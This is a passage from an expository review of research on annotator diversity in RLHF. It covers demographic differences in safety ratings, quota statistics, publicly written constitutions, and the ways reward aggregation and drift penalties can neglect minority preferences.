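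No panel could have pleased most people. In the US sample, even the most popular model was the participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% by chance. People also differed when they asked the same thing, as in a cluster of prompts about whether God exists, which came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Participants also disagreed about what a model is for. They gave factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100, but alignment with their own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

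Every rater in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) judged the same 350 conversations, whereas people in PRISM mostly rated different ones. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers recruited 123 US raters, aiming for equal numbers in twelve groups formed by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. They removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the three to five that most projects collect. They counted a rating as unsafe if the person answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems.

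Expertise made a large difference. The raters' majority verdict differed from an in-house safety expert's on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert chose unsafe and the majority chose safe. The experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so their verdicts reflect company policy as well as danger.

The effect of demographics was less simple. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed these ratings together with those of 990 other conversations, using 252 raters in the United States and India. In its opening example, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will wait. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with nine of the 25 white raters.

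Homan and colleagues chose that conversation as an illustration, and it isn't typical. Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect once their statistical model held the other characteristics constant, but some combinations did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a problem. A developer who balanced a pool by race and by gender separately could therefore still get the wrong mix of raters. But these estimates come from small groups, with only 24 East Asian raters in total. Age also mattered, but the paper is inconsistent about whether older raters reported more unsafe conversations or fewer.

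### When annotators have little to choose between

Annotators with different values can express those differences only if the answers they choose between also differ. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and, for each, chose one of four answers. Two answers leaned in opposite directions on some question of values, one was balanced, and one was Llama's ordinary reply. Most of the prompts tested one of two divisions that an earlier worldwide survey had identified, either between secular and traditional values or between self-expression (personal autonomy) and "survival" values, which stress physical and economic security.

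In all five countries, people's scores centred on the balanced position and spread widely in every direction. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models and used another model to classify the replies. In English, almost all the replies fell on the side of secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range or further in the same direction.

Chance accounts for some of the spread among people. Each person saw about 14 prompts on these two divisions, so their score on each division is an average of about seven choices. If people picked at random among the three hand-written answers, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. But chance doesn't explain why people's scores centred on the balanced position while the models' scores all fell to one side of it.

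This matters for RLHF because developers usually sample a model several times to get the answers that annotators compare. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers this way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. An annotator who would have preferred a traditional answer usually had none to pick, so their choice reflected some other preference, perhaps about style. Asking a single model to write four answers together and represent diverse values raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

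The researchers tested how much this affects training by replacing the annotators with an AI judge that always preferred one kind of value. The judge labelled answers to the PRISM prompts, and the researchers trained Llama models on the labels. With the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the untrained ones at close to the chance rate. With answers that one model had written together, the win rates rose to about 70–90%. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the higher win rates show that the models could learn its preference, but not that people would like the outcome. Still, a developer who pays for a more varied pool of annotators but keeps the usual answers may see little benefit.

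Zhang and colleagues used the new method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, paying $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare their choices.

### How much do demographics predict?

Other work has found much smaller differences between demographic groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments on 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a colleague who is spreading lies. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550 chose between two actions, one of which expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Raters from the United States and raters from England both chose the assertive action 49% of the time and the empathetic one 42%. Men and women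 differed by at most two percentage points on each of the four traits. The largest gap between age groups was in empathy, at 47% for people under 35 and 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

These figures are averages over many dilemmas, so they can hide opposite choices in individual ones. If all the young raters and none of the older ones favoured confrontation in one dilemma, and the reverse happened in the next, both groups would average 50%. Also, most raters were American or British, and the dilemmas were about personal conduct rather than race or religion, where groups might differ more.

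People nevertheless disagreed a great deal about individual dilemmas, and AI models did not reproduce that disagreement. On dilemmas where people split evenly, repeated answers from the same model agreed more than 91% of the time on average, and ten models from different families agreed more than 83% of the time. Combining AI judges from several companies would therefore be a poor way to recover the variety of human opinion on questions like these.

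Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, trained hate-speech classifiers to predict whether a particular annotator would call a comment hateful or offensive, with and without that annotator's demographic details. On a dataset of 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators, adding the details changed the AUC of five ordinary trained models by between −0.11 and +0.60 points (here on a scale from 0 to 100). On a smaller dataset with almost nine judgments per comment, the changes ranged from −0.22 to +7.53 points. When the researchers instead put the details in a prompt to an untrained classifier, performance fell in five of six tests.

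The demographic details helped most when annotators had largely agreed on the training comments but disagreed on the test comments. This makes sense because in most clear cases the text alone is enough, so demographics add nothing. The average gain can therefore be small even when the effect on a few divisive comments is large. Cai and Zafarani also point to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern across a group explains the behaviour of each person in it.

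In Homan and colleagues' main models of safety ratings, demographics and the phase of data collection together accounted for 28–30% of the variation. This is a rough upper limit for demographics alone, which probably account for much less, because the phases differed in both raters and conversations and produced the largest differences.

### What a demographic quota can and can't do

Suppose that two groups of equal size judge an answer, and that shares p₁ and p₂ of them call it unsafe. The share across both groups is p, the average of the two. The variance of individual verdicts then divides into two parts:

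p(1 − p) = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/2 + (p₁ − p₂)²/4.

The first part is disagreement within the groups, and the second is the difference between them. The table below gives both parts for several pairs of groups, including one with the percentages from the lynching conversation (36% and 70%).

| Share of each group that says "unsafe" | Variation that lies between the groups | Chance that two people in the same group disagree | Chance that two people in different groups disagree |
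|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% and 60% | 4% | 48% | 52% |
| 36% and 70% | 12% | 44% | 56% |
| 10% and 90% | 64% | 18% | 82% |

Even with the gap between groups on the lynching conversation, 88% of the variation in judgments lies within the groups. If a pool had only one Black annotator, there would be a 30% chance that this annotator did not call that conversation unsafe, so meeting a quota of one would not guarantee that the pool includes the view the quota was meant to add.

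Quotas are better at correcting an average. If 90% of a pool came from the group in which 36% object, about 39% of its labels would be "unsafe", compared with 53% for both groups combined. A balanced pool would remove this 14-point bias, but hiring more people in the same proportions would not. Balancing reduces noise only slightly. With 100 annotators, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points if they are drawn at random from the combined population and 4.7 if exactly half come from each group.

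The correction also assumes that the people recruited resemble the rest of their group, which may not be true of English-speaking crowdworkers. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank recommend borrowing methods from opinion surveys, such as defining the target population first, recruiting through several channels, and weighting the results to correct any remaining imbalance. However, weighting can adjust only for characteristics the developer has recorded.

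Annotators could also be recruited by their opinions, but a questionnaire may not predict their labels well either. In PRISM, the qualities that people called important beforehand correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. The surest way to capture a range of views on a particular answer is to ask many people about it, but this is expensive. Collecting 104 ratings per conversation, as Aroyo and colleagues did, takes about 20 to 35 times as many judgments as the usual three to five.

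### Which questions need a representative pool?

Whether a developer should pay for that variety depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles that lead to different answers: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence and exercising authority.

When annotators are there to apply the designers' judgment, they don't need to represent the public, and a designer who disagrees with a label can overrule it. If the labels from Aroyo and colleagues' in-house experts are taken as correct, the crowd's majority was wrong on a third of the conversations.

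When annotators supply evidence, the right pool depends on what the evidence is about. A proportional sample suits questions about a community's views, though people who are unusually good at judging what others think could also answer them. Checking a medication dose requires experts, even if they don't represent the population. Proportional sampling can work badly for finding harms, because a group that makes up 1% of the population would supply only one annotator in a pool of 100. Aroyo and colleagues' balanced groups are better for finding harms, but because they aren't proportional to the population, their majority verdict doesn't estimate US opinion unless it is reweighted.

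A representative or randomly chosen pool is essential only in the authority role. Coyne argues that because nobody elected the annotators, their claim to decide for others rests on having been chosen fairly from the public. A pool recruited for convenience has no such claim, even if its answers match public opinion. The developer must also agree to be bound by the result. A company that recruits a cross-section of the public and then removes people who disagree with its staff defeats the purpose of recruiting them. If it still advertises the result as public input, it may appear to have handed over responsibility that it has kept.

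A single model has to handle questions of all these kinds, so Coyne recommends separate labelling processes instead of one pool of annotators for everything. The designers can settle the model's tone, people with medical knowledge can check doses, and a sample of the community can say whether quoting a song's offensive lyrics is acceptable. A representative body should decide whether the model takes a stance on a disputed election. Running several processes adds cost, but developers then pay for a representative sample only on the questions that need one.

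## Does a more varied annotator pool change the trained model?

Different groups of annotators can give different labels without producing noticeably different models. Training merges thousands of judgments, which usually vary more within groups than between them. To find out whether the pool matters, researchers have to train models on different people's judgments and compare the results.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of 1,761 chatbot answers from 1,095 people, about half of them in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness, which meant recognising and considering the user's feelings. About three people rated each answer. Participants earned roughly $6,000 in total,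 or $1.10 for each answer they rated on all five scales.

Every prompt concerned gender, and the answers came from a small model without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told the model to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. Raters therefore saw a wider range of views than annotators usually do. Zhang and colleagues found that when developers sample one assistant repeatedly, the answers rarely express traditional values.

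### How the groups' ratings differed

Seven differences between groups were statistically significant. Each odds ratio below compares two groups' odds of giving the same answer a higher rating, holding their other characteristics constant. The last column converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming half of the comparison group agreed with the description.

| Group and comparison group | Description of the answer | Odds ratio | Share of the first group agreeing |
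|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black participants, compared with white | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black participants, compared with white | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
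| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

Ali and colleagues describe the first result as men rating answers 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, so the gap in the share of people who agree is only about five percentage points. Of the 70 differences the researchers estimated, these seven had p-values of about 0.01 or less, and chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five scales.

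### Training on one group's ratings

The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. In each comparison, both groups supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and classified each answer as emotionally aware or not.

The choice of group changed the models. Averaged across all seven models, training on liberals' ratings raised the emotional-awareness score by 0.049 compared with training on conservatives' ratings (p = 0.010). Because the judgments were yes or no, that means 4.9 more emotionally aware answers per hundred. White participants' ratings raised the score by 0.046 compared with Black participants' ratings (p = 0.001). Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's (p = 0.002).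 The choice of group for one measure did not significantly affect scores on the other. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings made no clear difference to emotional awareness.

The direction of these differences is consistent with the ratings. Conservatives and Black participants accepted more answers as emotionally aware, and men called fewer answers toxic, so training on their labels probably changed the models less. But not everyone would consider a higher score an improvement. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge emotional awareness, and its judgments may be closer to those of liberal or white participants. They didn't ask the groups to rate the trained models' answers. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might have suited Black users better, even with a lower score.

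Two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 answers, and the average agreement was 85%. With so few answers, that figure is uncertain by about five points, and the check can't show whether the scorer is biased towards one group's standard.

The low p-values also don't account for chance in which people were sampled and which answers they rated. All seven models learned from the same ratings, so their agreement suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the model, but another sample of people might not reproduce it. Only 138 participants were Black, and each participant rated five answers drawn at random, which limits that comparison to about 690 ratings from each group. Two random sets of that size would have only about a third of their answers in common, so part of the difference between the two sets of models could come from which answers each group happened to see.

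Noise in the ratings may also have contributed. On a reliability scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, liberals scored 0.39 on toxicity and conservatives 0.33. If conservatives' emotional-awareness ratings were also less consistent, training on them would have changed the model less, regardless of the raters' values. Noise is less likely to explain the gender result, because men and women both scored 0.38.

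None of these comparisons tests a mixed pool against a narrow one of the same size. The researchers did train models on everyone's toxicity ratings, but that dataset was about twice as large as the men's or the women's. The experiment shows that replacing one group of annotators with another can change a model, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of adding a second group to the first.

### Keeping, averaging or outvoting disagreement

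For about 85% of the answers, the raters did not all choose the same point on the scale. Ali and colleagues handled this disagreement in five ways and trained the seven models on each of the five resulting versions of the toxicity data. The table gives the change in toxicity compared with the models before training. The label counts follow from the descriptions in the paper's supplement, and the last is an estimate.

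| Treatment of the ratings | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Pick one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement contains information about safety that voting removes. But keeping every rating also supplied three times as many labels as a majority vote, while requiring unanimity left about a twentieth of them. The unanimous labels may have had a small effect only because there were so few.

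Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, since each gives one label per answer, and averaging lowered toxicity by 45% more. However, majority voting in this experiment often came close to choosing a rating at random, because the researchers broke ties randomly. Two raters who disagree always tie, and so do three raters who choose 1, 2 and 5. These ties probably explain why majority voting did little better than picking one person's rating. It might have done much better with ten or twenty raters per answer, or with only two rating options.

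The success of averaging doesn't show that minority views made the models safer. Averaging would also perform best if all the disagreement were noise, because independent errors partly cancel. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people often answer questions on which they hold no real opinion, or interpret the same question differently, and both look like disagreement in the data. Ali and colleagues had already removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or giving suspiciously uniform ratings, so keeping every rating might work less well on uncleaned data. To separate noise from differences between groups, researchers could compare ratings averaged over three people from the same group with ratings averaged over three people from different groups.

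How the researchers processed the ratings affected toxicity more than who gave them. The choice between averaging and majority voting changed toxicity by 0.071, about twice the 0.035 difference between an all-female and an all-male pool. The rating scale also had a slightly larger effect than gender. Five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198. The researchers made the shorter scales by converting the five-point ratings, and they dropped neutral ratings from the yes-or-no version, so fewer labels may again explain part of the gap.

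The training algorithm made an even larger difference. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to a prompt and favours those above the group's average, lowered it by only 0.020. These figures come from one implementation of each method, so they don't establish that DPO generally works better than GRPO.

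A model can also become much less toxic by refusing to engage, which makes it less helpful. The researchers didn't score the trained models' helpfulness. They did test general knowledge, which changed by less than three points in five of the seven models.

### Letting the public write the principles

A varied group of people can also influence a model without labelling any answers. In Constitutional AI, a language model does the labelling, guided by written principles, so developers can ask the public to supply the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project that tried this. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not balance the sample by race. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

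Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after voting on at least 30. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive statements, 275 remained.

A simple majority was not enough for a statement to enter the constitution. An algorithm first sorted participants into two groups according to their votes, one with roughly two thirds of the people and the other with the rest. Each statement then received a score for consensus across the groups:

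consensus = P(agree | first group) × P(agree | second group).

A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.57, while one with 86% in both scores 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the AI judge. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

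*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses the project as a step towards more democratic AI but cautions that it still involves a kind of majority rule. The consensus score gives some protection because either of the two groups can block a statement, but a smaller minority can't. For example, if 5% of participants reject a statement that everyone else accepts, and they all belong to the smaller group, they make up about 14% of that group, so the statement scores 0.86 and passes. The process also leaves out the most divisive questions, because statements on which the groups disagree score poorly.

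Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness, the prompts, the number of training steps and the random seeds. They measured social bias with BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. Some questions don't give enough information for an answer, so a model that names someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype.

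| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Bias fell most in the disability category, and the public constitution, unlike Anthropic's, specifically asked for answers that are accessible to people with disabilities. The two models scored almost equally on knowledge, mathematics and helpfulness. Raters slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness. Its lead of 22 Elo points corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons, a difference the researchers call only just significant.

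The public model was no more representative of public opinion than the other model. On the poll questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used, its answers matched those of every political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model declining more often to give an opinion, probably because the public constitution stressed impartiality. Declining more often may also have lowered its bias scores, since the unbiased answer to an ambiguous BBQ question is that there isn't enough information. On factual controversies, however, the public model was more likely to answer. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused.

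Because only the constitutions differed, the experiment is good evidence that changing the principles changed the model, but it can't show that the diversity of the people who wrote them lowered the bias. A few developers who wrote the same principles would have produced the same model. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and described good behaviour more often than bad. Testing the effect of diversity would require constitutions from several broad and several narrow panels, all written by the same procedure.

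It is also unclear how closely the models followed their constitutions. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on designing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such models follow specific principles.

Still, the approach is cheap to scale up, because the panel writes its principles only once. The drawback is that the AI judge has to interpret those principles. People who agree that an answer should be unbiased may disagree about which of two answers is less biased, and the constitution doesn't specify whose reading should prevail.

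### Trials that vary the pool itself

As of late 2026, no published trial seems to have trained language models on equally large sets of labels from narrow and varied annotator pools and compared the models' biases. Comparing models trained on existing datasets can't isolate the effect of the annotator pool. *MixDPO* (2026), for example, tests a training method on PRISM and on Anthropic's early data, which came from far fewer annotators. Those datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so a difference in results could have many causes.

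In the closest experiment, *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used people's choices between pairs of movement clips to train reward models for simulated robots that run, walk and hop. It drew labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators while keeping the total number of pairs the same. Robots trained with ordinary reward models, which give every clip a single score, performed worse as the pool grew. Results hardly changed with pool size for the paper's own design, which combines four scoring components and adjusts their weights for each clip. With ten annotators, this design had almost no advantage over a version with one component, but with 100 it averaged 84.3 on the simulator's performance scale, against 77.4 for the one-component version.

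Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to conflicting standards among annotators in a larger pool. One annotator may favour a stable gait and another fast progress, and a single score can only be a compromise between them. But if they chose annotators at random, the pools should not have differed much in diversity. On average, a random pool of N people has 1 − 1/N of the population's variance, or 90% for ten people and 99% for 100. The large decline may therefore be partly due to which ten people they happened to draw.

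The robot results are weak evidence about bias in a chatbot. The simulator has its own measure of success, so differences in annotators' tastes can only hinder training. When people disagree about a religious or political answer, there may be no such measure, and representing the disagreement may be the reason for recruiting a varied pool. The experiment does suggest that adding annotators without changing the reward model can make training worse.

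Another controlled experiment varied the subject of the questions rather than the people judging the answers. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) had native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rate answers to questions about culture, such as social customs and proverbs. They trained a Llama model on the same number of preference pairs in each of three conditions: all about the raters' own culture, all about foreign cultures, or half about each. The mixture gave the best results on questions about the raters' own culture, and training only on foreign cultures gave the worst. The reported gains were about 0.2 points out of 10 for Chinese culture and 0.5 for Arab culture.

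Guo and colleagues also found that relevant knowledge can matter more than the size of the pool. Only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators supplied the main ratings. On questions about Chinese culture, training on these ratings raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 6.49 to 6.90, while training on general human preferences in Chinese lowered it to 6.13. This comparison gives the cultural ratings an advantage, because the test questions came from the same collection. The ratings helped little when a model started with limited knowledge of a culture. Mistral 7B's score for Chinese culture rose only from 3.53 to 3.61, since choosing between answers doesn't teach a model much about customs that were missing from its earlier training.

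Recruiting more people from a neglected group may not be enough either. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that existing language models agreed least with the largest group of annotators (169 people) in its content-moderation data. The researchers suspect that the mismatch comes from pretraining, in which case a more varied pool would do little to remove it. They didn't train a model on the pool, so this remains a hypothesis. Changing how training uses the labels may help more. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) balanced preferences from seven countries during training, and its reward model for minority preferences improved by up to 7 points over the baseline.

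Ali and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how large a direct trial would need to be. Suppose researchers trained one model on conservatives' ratings and another on the same number of ratings, split equally between conservatives and liberals. If the effect grows in proportion to the liberal share, the mixed pool would raise the rate of emotionally aware answers by about 2.5 percentage points, half the difference between the two single-group models. With rates near 50%, the researchers would need about 6,300 rated answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Using human raters instead of an AI scorer would cost about $14,000, at $1.10 per rated answer. The researchers would also need to repeat the training with different samples of annotators, because a single pair of pools could differ by chance.

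## What happens when conflicting judgments are merged into one reward?

A varied pool of annotators can still produce a one-sided model, because RLHF merges all their labels into a single score for each answer. Suppose two groups compare answers A and B, which the supervised baseline gives equally often. Group 1 supplies 60% of the labels and prefers A 90% of the time. Group 2 supplies the other 40% and prefers A only 20% of the time. The pooled preference for A is

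0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%.

A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these labels scores A higher by ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. A drift penalty of β = 0.1 multiplies that difference by ten, so the best policy gives A about 99% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other pools. Its last two columns show the chance that a member of each group receives the answer they prefer, assuming the group's percentages are shares of its members.

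| Group 1's share of the labels | Pooled preference for A | Model gives A | Group 1 gets its preferred answer | Group 2 gets its preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 99% | 89% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 81% | 27% |
| 40% | 48% | 31% | 35% | 61% |

Balancing the pool barely helps group 2, because the model starts to favour B only when group 1's share of the labels falls below 43%. Around that point, a small change in recruitment has a large effect on the model. Majority voting widens A's lead. If three random annotators from the original pool vote on each pair, A wins 68% of the votes instead of 62%, and its lead in reward grows from 0.49 to 0.74. This is another reason to keep every rating, and doing so also worked better than majority voting in Ali and colleagues' experiment.

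If the groups make up 60% and 40% of users, a model that always gives A satisfies 62% of them. Giving A to group 1 and B to group 2 would satisfy 86%, but that requires identifying each user's group.

### What a single reward measures

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when annotators differ in ways the reward model can't observe, the model ranks each answer by its average win rate against all the other answers. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

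Under this rule, an answer's rank can depend on which other answers annotators compare it with. Suppose 60% of annotators rank answer A first, B second and C third, and the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the reward model scores B highest. If annotators had compared only A and B, the reward model would have scored A higher.

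Annotators can also gain by lying. In this example, the 60% could falsely report that they prefer C to B. B's average would fall to 40%, and A would rank first.

The Borda count also gives too little weight to strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and −1 point to the others, who find it a minor inconvenience, its average value is 1.2 points. But answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the assistant to leave it out.

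The reward ranks answers by average value when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, as they would if all the disagreement were ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without such an assumption, no fixed procedure can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Their own method at least shows where annotators disagree, because it learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on Anthropic's early dataset, in which some labels rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model the type of each label. The answers themselves explained 53% of the variation in scores for the mixed data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels.

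A developer can then judge each answer by the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that some annotators would strongly dislike. In one version of the method, this reduced how often the reward model scored the harmful answer higher on jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 32.1% to 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. An ordinary reward model trained on the same mixture scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of the prompts, and its helpfulness accuracy was 68.2%. These figures are for reward models, not for policies trained on them.

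### Preference collapse

The policy can neglect a minority even when the reward describes people's preferences perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace this to the penalty for drifting from the baseline. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the policy's odds of giving A instead of B are the baseline's odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer A. If people prefer B by 60% to 40% but the baseline gives A nine times as often as B, the trained policy still gives A 86% of the time, or 98.5% if the baseline's odds are 99 to 1. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy virtually ignores minority preferences.

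Dropping the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because a policy that only maximises the reward gives A every time, even if just 51% of people prefer it. The 99% in the pooling example also came from a weak penalty, because the baseline there gave both answers equally often.

To see whether real baselines are this lopsided, the researchers sampled two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small models. The baseline usually gave one answer a far higher probability than the other. But these are probabilities of exact wordings, which shrink as a text gets longer. A model can express the same opinion in thousands of ways, so the comparison doesn't show how often it expresses each opinion.

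Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the drift penalty with a bonus for varied answers. The policy maximises the average of r(x, y) − log π(y|x), and the solution is

π(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / [sum of exp(r(x, y′)) over all answers y′].

The formula no longer includes the baseline, so the policy in the pooling example would choose A over B 62% of the time, regardless of the baseline's probabilities for them. But the bonus would also encourage gibberish if it applied to every possible text. The researchers therefore used it only for answers that have a reasonable probability under the baseline, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest.

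On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, this reduced the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. Average answer length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, and perplexity (lower is better) rose from 4.82 to 5.64. The test compared the policy with the reward model rather than with people, so it doesn't show that users would be happier.

Giving answers in proportion to how many people prefer them can satisfy fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. In the pooling example, giving A 62% of the time instead of always raises group 2's chance of receiving its preferred answer from 20% to 43%. It lowers group 1's chance from 89% to 60% and the overall chance from 62% to 53%. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the aim is to please as many users as possible or to keep minority views available.

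### How much average satisfaction can RLHF lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how far a trained model can fall short of the best average outcome for its users. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the achievable average utility.

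They assume that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1, that these values are comparable between people, and that labels are unlimited. Each person follows their own Bradley–Terry formula, choosing an answer worth u over one worth v with probability σ(κ(u − v)), where κ measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. Since people choose more reliably when the difference in value is large, the labels carry some information about the strength of preferences, but not enough.

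Suppose κ = 4 and 5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 95% value the special answer at 0 and the others at about 0.025. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority picks it 98% of the time, while the majority picks the other answer about 52.5% of the time. These preferences cancel out, so every pair of answers splits 50–50 and the special answer can't be identified from the labels. But its average value is 0.05, about twice that of any other answer (0.024).

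Gölz and colleagues use this kind of population to prove that, when each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)).

RLHF without a limit on drift has a distortion of at most the square of this number.

| κ | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF, no drift limit |
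|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

When drift is limited, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with κ, and DPO's distortion is the same in this model. The proof uses three answers, one of which appears in nearly all the comparisons. The reward model fits that answer well but ranks the other two in the wrong order. The baseline almost never gives the common answer, so the policy has to choose between the two that are ranked wrongly. The proof requires the answers that annotators compare to differ greatly from those the baseline produces. It is not known whether RLHF can do this badly when the compared answers match the baseline's.

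Another training method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without a drift limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, without using a single score. Its guarantee covers only average utility, so it doesn't protect minorities. In the pooling example, without a drift limit, it would always give A, because A wins 62% of the time.

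### Training for the worst-off group

A developer who wants to protect minorities can learn a separate reward for each group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this without knowing the groups in advance:

1. Start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts their labels.
2. Retrain each reward model on the labels of its assigned annotators, then repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
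3. Find the group whose reward is lowest under the current policy.
4. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual drift penalty, then return to step 3.

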